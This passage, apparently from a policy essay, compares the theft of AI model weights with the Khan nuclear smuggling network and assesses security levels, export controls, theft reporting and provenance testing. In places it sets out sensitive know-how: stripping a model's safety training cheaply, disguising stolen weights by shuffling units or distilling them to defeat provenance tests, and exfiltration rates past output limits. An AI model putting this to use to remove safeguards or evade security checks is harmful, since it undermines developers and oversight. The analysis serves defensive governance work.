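| Highly enriched uranium | Weights | Make a bomb | Load the weights onto chips |

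### Code and chips

Training methods and code resemble centrifuge drawings in that a thief can copy them unnoticed but needs an industrial plant to make much use of them. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. The alleged copying is close to what Khan did at FDO. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that in 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours. Anyone who obtained such files would still need a large training run to turn them into a leading model. A run on 40,000 chips draws about 40 megawatts, so it should be easier to find than the centrifuge plants at Natanz and Yongbyon.

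Chip smugglers use some of the same methods as Khan's network. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes a group that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, with false shipping papers, before American authorities broke it up. At 2025 prices that was around 5,000 chips. Training a model that has one trillion weights and uses 100 billion of them per token takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each smuggled chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the job would take

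1.2 × 10²⁵ / (5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 6 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about ten weeks. Libya's crates of P-2 parts were useless without rotors. A chip arrives finished and is useful in almost any number. Smuggled chips are therefore more valuable to a buyer than centrifuge parts were, although the buyer still has to do something with them that inspectors could find.

### Distillation

A developer can also acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The current dispute is about Chinese companies using false accounts to distill American models, against the owners' terms of use.

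According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. That September, an NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, named six Chinese companies, said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

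Three American developers reported these campaigns, so there is little doubt that they happened, but how much they contributed is much less certain. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither was on the market by then, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. Just Security, which favours sanctions on the companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a campaign adds.

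Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to its own design work. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, defends this claim by noting that the company's next model, K3.1 Pro, improved again after American developers had strengthened their defences. This is weak evidence because K3.1 Pro is largely K3 with further training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and Moonshot could still have used any data it had collected earlier.

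The computing involved is small. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would add up to 32 billion tokens. Training a student that uses 100 billion weights per token on all of them would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP,

which is 0.16% of the full training run above. The MIRI draft treaty would allow a run of this size with inspectors' approval. A small volume of data can still have a large effect, because worked examples of good reasoning teach a model more per token than ordinary web text does.

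Distillation requires a student model that is already capable, and someone has to train that model. It therefore bypasses only part of production, much as buying low-enriched uranium would. Starting with low-enriched uranium saves about three quarters of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, but nobody has a comparable figure for distillation.

A company can buy records of other people's conversations with a model from someone other than the model's owner. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to block than direct attacks. Khan's middlemen in Dubai similarly separated the manufacturer from the final customer.

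### What is known about stolen weights

By early December 2026 no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading closed model. People have leaked weights from less guarded releases without needing sophisticated skills. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the files on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models.

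The lack of a confirmed state theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A victim still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and if it does, it may prefer to say nothing. The Dutch government kept quiet for 26 years about Khan's access to the 4-M centrifuge design.

### How complete the bypass is

Khan's customers had years of work ahead of them after a delivery, and at each stage they could make a mistake, leave traces or be exposed by a new informer. Iran's programme stayed unconfirmed for about 16 years, and Iran still had no bomb when it was confirmed. Other countries could therefore discover a programme very late and still have time to act.

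Stolen weights eliminate most of that delay. A state that already has suitable chips and software could copy a model in an afternoon and be using it within days. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) warns that a system which detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A state that steals a model doesn't need to train it, so there may be no forbidden run to detect, since the original developer may have trained the model legally.

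The closest nuclear precedent for copying an AI model's weights is a gift of finished bomb material. In a letter excerpted in the Washington Post in 2009, Khan wrote that China had given Pakistan 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two bombs. China has never confirmed this. If it is true, Pakistan could have built its first bombs without enriching any uranium itself. Such gifts are rare, partly because the giver loses material that was expensive to make, whereas the owner of an AI model still has the weights after someone copies them.

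A state can therefore bypass production monitoring completely by stealing a model. Theft helps much less if the state wants to keep up as new models come out. A centrifuge plant can keep enriching uranium year after year, but a state that has stolen one model still needs its own training run or another theft to get the next.

The stolen model would be very useful for that training run, because another model can be trained on its outputs. Someone with the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, and any reasoning that the developer hides from customers. The developer also can't cut off the thief's access, as it could a customer's. But the new training would take place on chips that inspectors might be watching.

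### Differences that make AI transfers harder to police

The nuclear comparison fails on copying. Khan's suppliers had to manufacture every part again for each customer, but a stolen model can be sent to any number of recipients at almost no cost. The United States could fly Libya's centrifuges out of the country, whereas no inspector could prove that a state had erased its last copy of a file. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that a leading case for controlling AI through chips, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), acknowledges that the spread of released model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

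Iran failed to clean away the particles that enriched uranium had left behind. A model file leaves no such physical residue, and wiping or destroying a disk can remove every sign that it held a model.

Theft of model weights is hard to detect, but it would be fairly easy to prove if inspectors obtained the file. The file would be better evidence than a uranium particle. The IAEA needed samples from Pakistan to help trace the particles found in Iran, whereas two files containing the same trillion numbers cannot have arisen independently. Even if the thief trained the model a little more, most of the numbers would probably stay close to the originals.

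**Skill.** A lack of tacit knowledge may have slowed Khan's customers. Someone who steals a model's weights already has much of the developer's skill. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run smaller models on home computers. Running a trillion-weight model requires professional engineers, but they are easy to find, since Moonshot has made K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, available for download. A closed model may have an unpublished design, in which case the thief would also want the code that runs it or someone who knows it, but that is a much smaller obstacle than balancing a centrifuge rotor.

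Removing a model's safeguards takes little skill too. In one experiment that Gomes describes, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of further training. That model is now very old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. The thief would still depend on experienced people to train a better successor.

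### Differences that make a stolen model matter less

A stolen AI model loses its advantage much faster than a stolen centrifuge design. North Korea's centrifuges of 2010 resembled a design that Khan had copied in the mid-1970s, and they were still good enough to make bomb material. An AI model's advantage shrinks as competitors catch up, and some of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. A thief therefore gains only the capabilities that the best open-weight model does not yet have.

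The size of that gap depends on how one measures it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match the scores of proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months for the whole history of open models.

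The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. A more important reason is that some use public tests and others use private ones, and developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in public scores in late 2026, but the lag in general ability may well be longer.

A simple sum shows what this means for a thief. If the thief takes a model h months before its release, open-weight models lag by L months, and it takes s months to get the stolen copy running, then the thief's advantage over everyone else lasts

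h + L − s months.

Assuming Raschka's lag, a state that stole a model on its release date and needed a month to set it up would have a two-month advantage. If it stole the model four months before release and the true lag was nine months, the advantage would last a year. Leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the two-month estimate is probably too low for a thief with good access.

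When open models lag closed ones by only a few months, there is less to gain from stealing a closed model, but the danger remains, since everyone can legally download the same capability a few months later. General scores can also hide differences in the abilities that governments worry about most. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing its weights. A state that wanted that ability might still find a closed model worth stealing, even if a free model were only three months behind on average.

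All these figures also come from a world without an agreement. If a treaty stopped large training runs, the developers of open-weight models would have to stop too, and the gap between their best model and a stolen one might close very slowly. Ageing therefore offers the least protection in the situation compute verification is meant for.

Unlike a bomb, which can be stored for years, an AI model does nothing unless chips are running it. This gives inspectors something to look for after a theft, which they would not have if a state bought a finished bomb and hid it. It also limits what thieves without much computing infrastructure can do. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud data centers, only 30 of which offer the chips that AI needs. A state in Libya's position, with money but little infrastructure, could run a few copies but would struggle to run more.

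Most of the states best able to steal a well-guarded model have enough chips to run it. Just Security cites an estimate that China has 14% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, compared with 74% for the United States. The need for chips would limit how widely China could use a stolen model, but would hardly prevent China from using it.

Running a model is also getting cheaper. Gomes cites a more than 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance between November 2022 and October 2024. A thief with a copy of an old model would not get that whole reduction, since much of it came from newer models that do the same work with fewer operations. The thief would still benefit from hardware that gets about 30% cheaper each year and from better software for running the model.

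Daley points to an opposing trend. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer, without another training run. This makes chips more important to someone who has stolen a model, and rules that count only training compute will miss a growing share of the compute that adds capability.

### How AI writers use the nuclear record

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often rely on a brief account of what the IAEA achieved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt large training runs, and it uses nuclear inspections as a model. It says the IAEA's methods make violations "detectable in practice" and credits the agency with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities and plutonium production in the early 2000s.

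This gives the IAEA too much credit, since an exile group revealed Natanz. The plutonium production consisted of small laboratory experiments, which Iran acknowledged under questioning in 2003. The IAEA was good at establishing the facts once it knew where to look, which is a narrower achievement than finding hidden plants.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' other example is better. In the 1990s the agency's own measurements showed that North Korea's declaration was false. They say the discrepancy led to North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that simplifies the history. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, and left in 2003 after the dispute about enrichment.

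In a 2023 article for CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade, David Backovsky and Joanna Bryson offer more general praise, referring to "decades of widely effective global governance of nuclear technology". Their view is supported by the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments expected. But inspections are only part of the reason. Most countries never tried to build a bomb, and alliances, cost and American pressure dissuaded some of those that considered it.

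Baker notes that the weapons programmes that the older safeguards missed all ended, or were discovered, before they produced a bomb. He concludes that inspectors could manage the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI training if governments prepare. In particular, governments would need to develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and to start with a limited system that they could expand, as they did with nuclear inspections.

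His history is sound, and his conclusion is reasonable for the case he considers, which is training on thousands of specialised chips. The conclusion does not extend to stolen weights. The nuclear programmes were discovered in time largely because making fissile material took so long, and someone who steals weights has no comparable stage to complete.

Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. In a study that Hatz summarises, the philosopher Toby Ord infers from this that the key ideas behind powerful AI would also leak, leaving rivals close behind. The history supports his prediction of a leak, but it also suggests that he may be too optimistic about the lead that would remain. The Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium for its copy of the American bomb, while a rival that obtained leaked model weights would face no such delay.

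Other writers reject the comparison. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) objects that the two technologies are too different. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American defence scholars, argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has few. They also argue that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. They add that AI has no equivalent to the scarce materials that nuclear technology depends on, which a group of suppliers can withhold.

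The first two arguments are largely right. Broad civilian use makes inspections more costly and intrusive, and because AI's value increases gradually, a model matters less as better ones appear. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about scarce materials is their weakest historically. Natural uranium was never very scarce, and Libya had more than 1,500 tonnes that it could not use. Enriched uranium was scarce because few countries could make it, and suppliers tried to withhold the machines needed to do so. Khan's network got round those controls, as did Iraq by building its own separators. Advanced chips are at least as hard to make as centrifuges, and fewer companies can make them, so AI is closer to the nuclear case on production than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Their argument is much stronger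 for finished models, which they describe as software that companies have commercial reasons to spread.

Daley takes a middle position. He calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", meaning that arms control offers useful ways to think about inspections, secrecy and how much doubt to accept, even if the AI race has a different logic. Hatz reaches a similar view after reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history. She found that many authors use that history for warnings, or for ideas bold enough to widen the debate, and that neither use requires the technologies to be very alike.

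Several critics in Hatz's review contrast software, which spreads easily, with tangible nuclear material. The Khan affair complicates that contrast because part of what Khan sold was also information, which the controls of the time barely covered.

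## Measures that could detect or prevent transfers of AI models

Copying a model takes almost no computing, so inspectors who account for chips will not notice it. An agreement that has to withstand theft also needs ways to stop the weights from being stolen, to warn other governments if they are, and to recognise a stolen copy when someone else runs it.

### Security at the source

Khan got centrifuge designs out of the Netherlands because his employer and the Almelo plant guarded them badly. Safeguards inspectors could not have prevented this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance that examines the IAEA as a possible model, notes that the agency verifies and reports, while national governments are responsible for physical protection.

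For AI developers, the most detailed standard comes from RAND (2024), an American research institute that interviewed 32 experts on security and AI. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. The top three are:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few people have access, and they use the weights only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
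| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for all weights not in public use, and supervised access for everyone | 8 |

Only SL5 addresses the theft that would matter most to a treaty. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible", and developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power.

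Developers have set themselves lower targets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. But its security standard did not cover state hackers who single out the company.

A limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the file. An engineer can memorise a model's design, but nobody can memorise a trillion weights. The text leaving one busy server comes to less than 20 kilobytes a second. If hardware held the server to that rate, a two-terabyte model would take

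2 × 10¹² / (2 × 10⁴) = 10⁸ seconds

to leave, or a little over three years. A service for 100 million people might need 2,900 such servers, which could together send 58 megabytes a second. A thief who controlled them all and used only 1% of that capacity would have the whole model in 40 days. This may be one reason why RAND's experts argued about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, and others said that they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

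The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory and hides it from the machine's owner while processing it. In 2024 RAND thought it was not yet ready for this purpose. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls it an industry standard that recent Nvidia chips support, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

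Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring what leaves a site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Foreign inspectors could in principle monitor the data leaving an AI company too. However, a model, unlike a missile, could be sent out in pieces among millions of ordinary messages, and the inspectors might come from the country most likely to steal the model.

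The main weakness of security at the source is that a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy, however well the others are protected. Every new data center or customer with its own copy adds a place to attack. Other governments would also find it hard to confirm that a developer was meeting the security standard it promised. Baker and colleagues suggest that confidential interviews could at least reveal whether employees follow the security rules that affect their daily work.

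### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the United States tried to control model weights in much the same way as suppliers control centrifuge parts. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control office, announced rules for advanced chips and "certain closed" model weights. A new control-list entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that exporting these weights to any country would require a licence, as would exporting the weights of some models made abroad with American technology. Models that anyone could download were exempt.

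The threshold was a crude measure of what a thief would gain. It would have covered a trillion-weight model trained on 20 trillion tokens if the model used all its weights for every token, but not if it used a tenth of them. A fixed threshold also covers less over time, as developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer operations.

Exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. There is therefore no record of how well the control on model weights might have worked.

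The next American attempt restricted access to models. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals everywhere from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models three days after releasing them. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the department was lifting the controls by 1 July. The order kept people from using the models through Anthropic's service but did not make the weights harder to steal.

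On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying restricted models on servers abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on key sensitive national data and for AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

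Exporters already had to register certain transfers before public comments closed on 15 November. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, cites a social media account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October.

China's distinction suits the problem of stolen weights better than the June order did, because customers of an online service never receive the weights. It does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

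| | Centrifuge parts | US rule of January 2025 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Listed parts, and since 2004 unlisted ones that the exporter knows are for a weapons programme | Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Transfer of restricted technology, including deployment of models abroad |
| Main exemption | Ordinary goods with no known weapons use | Open-weight models | Online services and public technology |
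| Who applies it | Members of supplier groups, through national laws | The United States | China |
| Status | In force | Withdrawn before compliance began | Draft, with registration in the meantime |

Model weights are in some ways easier to control than centrifuge parts. SCOPE, the Malaysian workshop, could say it thought its casings were for the oil industry, but anyone exporting a model's weights would know what they were. Most leading models also come from only two countries, so fewer governments would have to cooperate. Gomes points out that they would still have to coordinate outside any international agency, as governments do on nuclear export controls, which the IAEA does not run.

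A file is much harder to stop in transit. Customs officers could open the containers on the *BBC China*, but an encrypted model looks like any other encrypted data, and cloud companies routinely send terabytes between countries. A centrifuge plant also takes many shipments. If officials have a 30% chance of stopping each one, and an order needs 20, the chance that all of them get through is

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008,

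or less than one in a thousand. A model needs to get through only once. If the thief makes three attempts, at the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. After that the thief can make more copies without crossing another border.

Export licensing also depends on the exporter applying for a licence. Khan's suppliers lied about the customer, but they still had to fill in forms and hire ships. A hacker who steals model weights needs to do neither and is already breaking the law. The realistic benefit of export controls on weights is that law-abiding companies would place fewer copies in badly protected data centers abroad, where they could be stolen.

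By late 2026, American policy had returned to controlling hardware. A rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for many chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where Khan's associates once bought parts and metal. The rule might prevent a Chinese thief from renting American chips abroad to run a stolen model, but it would not affect chips already in China.

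### A duty to report theft

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state that believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of nuclear material must send the IAEA a special report without delay. A 1980 treaty on physical protection requires a state to inform other governments concerned if someone steals nuclear material. Neither rule covers stolen drawings like the ones Khan took.

An AI agreement could require a government to tell its treaty partners within days if it suspected someone had copied a covered model. The report would identify the model, its most dangerous abilities and the probable date of the copying. Partners could then repair the software the model was good at attacking, look for signs of its use and reassess what the suspected thief could do.

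AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the United States and China set up a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. The channel could help detect or prevent transfers of AI models, but AsiaOne does not say whether stolen models count as incidents.

A company may never discover that its model was stolen if the intruders deleted the access logs. If it does find out, it may not report the theft for fear of lawsuits and lost customers, and its government may want to keep the theft secret to protect the source that revealed it or to watch the thief for longer. Reporting is particularly awkward when the suspect is a party to the treaty, because the suspect would learn from the report how much the victim knows.

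Some of these problems have partial remedies. The duty to report could begin at reasonable suspicion, with penalties for concealment but none for being the victim of a theft. The first report could go to a small secretariat that did not pass it on to the suspect. But nobody could audit compliance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an inventory would show nothing missing.

### Recognising a stolen model

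Inspectors who obtained a suspect model could compare its weights with the original's, much as they compared particles from Iran with samples from Pakistan.

Training normally starts from random numbers, so corresponding weights in two separately trained models should be almost unrelated. If inspectors compare n pairs of unrelated weights, the correlation between them will typically differ from zero by about

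1/√n.

For 100 million pairs this is 0.0001. Suppose instead that a thief has copied the model and trained it further. If the extra training adds changes that are unrelated to the original weights and d times their typical size, the correlation falls from 1 to

1 / √(1 + d²).

Changes a tenth as large as a model's weights leave a correlation of 0.995 with the original weights. Changes as large as the weights leave a correlation of 0.71, still thousands of times what chance would produce. Real weights share some structure, so unrelated models may correlate more than this calculation implies, but the gap is wide enough to allow for that.

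A thief can hide a stolen model from a direct comparison of weights by shuffling the units within a layer and rearranging their connections to match, which leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Inspectors could undo the shuffle by pairing each unit with its closest counterpart in the original, or they could compare properties that do not depend on the order of the units. The only thorough disguise is to train a new model on the stolen one's outputs. Its weights would not match the original's, but the thief would need more computing power and the new model would probably be less capable.

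If inspectors can only ask a model questions, the evidence is weaker. Suppose they choose 1,000 questions to which unrelated models give the original's answer 30% of the time. Chance would make that figure vary by about 1.4 percentage points, so a suspect model that agreed 45% of the time would stand out. But a model trained on the original's answers, a process called distillation, would agree too, so the test could not show whether its developer had stolen the weights or only collected answers. Developers could also train a model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase, although a thief might remove this behavior with more training.

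Neither side would want to show its weights to the other. Harack describes how they could avoid this by inspecting a piece of code together, running it on their private data and seeing only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the approach with data that each kept from the others. For a provenance test, the code would compare the two sets of weights and report only whether they matched.

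For the most sensitive models, Harack proposes a neutral data center that both governments oversee. While running its models, each state would record cryptographic commitments, which are digital seals on its files. The center could later use these to check that the state had submitted the real files. He expects a complete system to take a few years of research and engineering.

Provenance tests are useful only if inspectors can obtain the right file or query the right model. A state that keeps a stolen model on an undeclared server will not record commitments for it, and will submit something else for testing. The tests are therefore best for settling disputes about a model that someone has already found.

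### Rules on possession and use

Article II of the NPT bans non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring a bomb by any route, including as a gift, whereas the MIRI draft treaty does not restrict running existing models.

A broader treaty could allow a state to hold or run a listed model only if it can account for where the model came from. The state would have to point to its own training records, a licence from the owner or a public release. Having a listed model without any of these would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to prove who stole the model or how.

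Listing models by origin also avoids the difficulty of measuring their capabilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but that AI capabilities "have no equivalent". Checking what a model can do may require inspectors as capable as its developers. The original developer of a stolen model will usually have done most of that testing already, so inspectors would only have to recognise the model or something derived from it.

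Chips could enforce such a rule directly. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of encrypting every copy of a model so that only chips with approved security features could decrypt it. Someone who copied the encrypted file would be unable to use it. This would protect against theft better than any inspection, but the developer's own chips must hold the decrypted weights in some form to run the model, and their security features are not yet reliable. A thief who obtained an unencrypted copy could also run it on older hardware.

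A ban on possessing a model is otherwise very hard to check, because inspectors have nothing to measure when the model is on a disk in a drawer. Running it on a single server is only slightly easier to detect. The ban also couldn't cover open-weight models, because a government can't sensibly prohibit a file that anyone may already have downloaded.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

National intelligence agencies, which discovered Libya's purchases, could also look for stolen models. Baker and colleagues advise against giving an international body its own spies, because this would create a new espionage risk for states. Smaller states could instead rely on larger states' intelligence. If the United States and China had an agreement, each would have its own reasons to watch the other.

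Past treaties legitimized some of this surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 and found ten clauses that forbade interference with another state's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and seven that prohibited concealment. All 17 were in bilateral treaties. An AI treaty could include similar clauses about data centers, but satellites cannot show which model a data center is running. To find out, an agency would probably have to recruit an insider or hack into the network. No state is likely to permit hacking, because hackers looking for a stolen model could also copy the data center's own models.

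Whistleblowers can provide the same information without a break-in, but they need better protection than Frits Veerman had at FDO. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of the claims their employer makes to inspectors and report false ones anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly and in person. If they met everyone, the meetings would not reveal who had talked.

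The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If each of n people independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% among the 287 contributors whom OpenAI listed for GPT-4. It would be less than 10% for a team of ten running a stolen model, and an intelligence service would choose the ten for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues warn that developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. Whistleblower protection would probably achieve more at the company whose model was stolen, where security staff might know of a theft that their managers wanted to keep quiet.

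Governments that pass on tips also need to protect their sources. A government could give inspectors a location without explaining how it identified the site, and the inspectors could visit it along with several others so that the inspected state could not tell which visit followed a tip. The inspectors would then have to find their own evidence, because they could not cite the government's.

Governments may still be unwilling to accuse anyone. Challenge inspections let one party demand an urgent visit to another, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have historically not requested them when a great power backed the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. An automatic trigger makes sense for a hidden training run, but a stolen model on one server would not cause a large enough anomaly to trigger an inspection.

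### What the IAEA's own tools offer

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for AI counterparts. She grouped them by where the information comes from: the state itself, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports and tips from governments. She then judged how feasible each counterpart would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be ready. Her article discusses three tools in detail:

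| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Krawec's rating | Bearing on transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | A public collection of AI news, papers, leaks and hardware shipping data | High | Could record public leaks and chip shipments |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about computing use, audits, incidents and misuse | Medium | Could include thefts if developers chose to report them |
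| Physical inventory list | Developers list all the hardware in a data center | Low | Shows missing chips, but not copied weights |

A database of open-source information is the easiest measure to build because it needs no state's consent. At the IAEA, software searches the web for keywords, adds new items twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour each day correcting the results. An AI version would have picked up the LLaMA leak, but it would be much less likely to detect theft by a state, which has no reason to publish anything.

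Voluntary reporting is more closely connected to transfers in nuclear safeguards than in Krawec's AI version. States use it to tell the IAEA about exports and imports of uranium concentrate that they are not required to declare. Krawec's version is mostly about openness, and it lists incident reports but does not mention stolen weights. The hardware inventory would help against chip smuggling. It includes storage devices but does not record what is on them.

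None of the three was designed to find a stolen model. The IAEA's most direct tools for dealing with transfers are its import and export reports and the unit that studies suspicious trade enquiries. An AI agency could adapt the reports by having both sender and recipient declare every authorised copy of a covered model. But these declarations would miss a theft that the victim hadn't noticed, since neither the thief nor the victim would report it.

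### Ordinary computers and secrets

Closing the remaining gaps could mean monitoring small clusters and even consumer hardware, which is partly why Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing. They also warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

The secrecy part of this objection has a fairly good answer. A nuclear inspector who sees a centrifuge may remember it, but Harack argues that both sides can check verification code line by line to make sure it keeps only what the task requires. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance*, the longer study behind his essay, concludes that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. It also suggests that verifying rules for data centers might take only a few years of serious effort.

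Confidential computing is a less convincing answer for the most valuable secrets, because Harack himself doubts that the current technology would stop a great power. Inspectors are also a risk, since one who learned how a leading developer worked could expect job offers from its competitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers earn $500,000 to $3 million.

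Better privacy technology also would not reduce the number of machines that need monitoring, because the code or device must still be on every machine that might run a stolen model. The world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would fill about 2.5 million eight-chip servers. If inspectors tested every server and the test had a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, each round would produce around 250 false alarms to investigate. The number of machines to check would grow as the computing needed for a given capability fell.

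A treaty could limit the intrusion by allowing wider checks only after a reported theft or a credible tip, at specified places and for a fixed period. The Additional Protocol similarly lets inspectors take samples at a location they name. Most owners of small clusters would then never be inspected, but a theft that nobody noticed would not lead to any checks.
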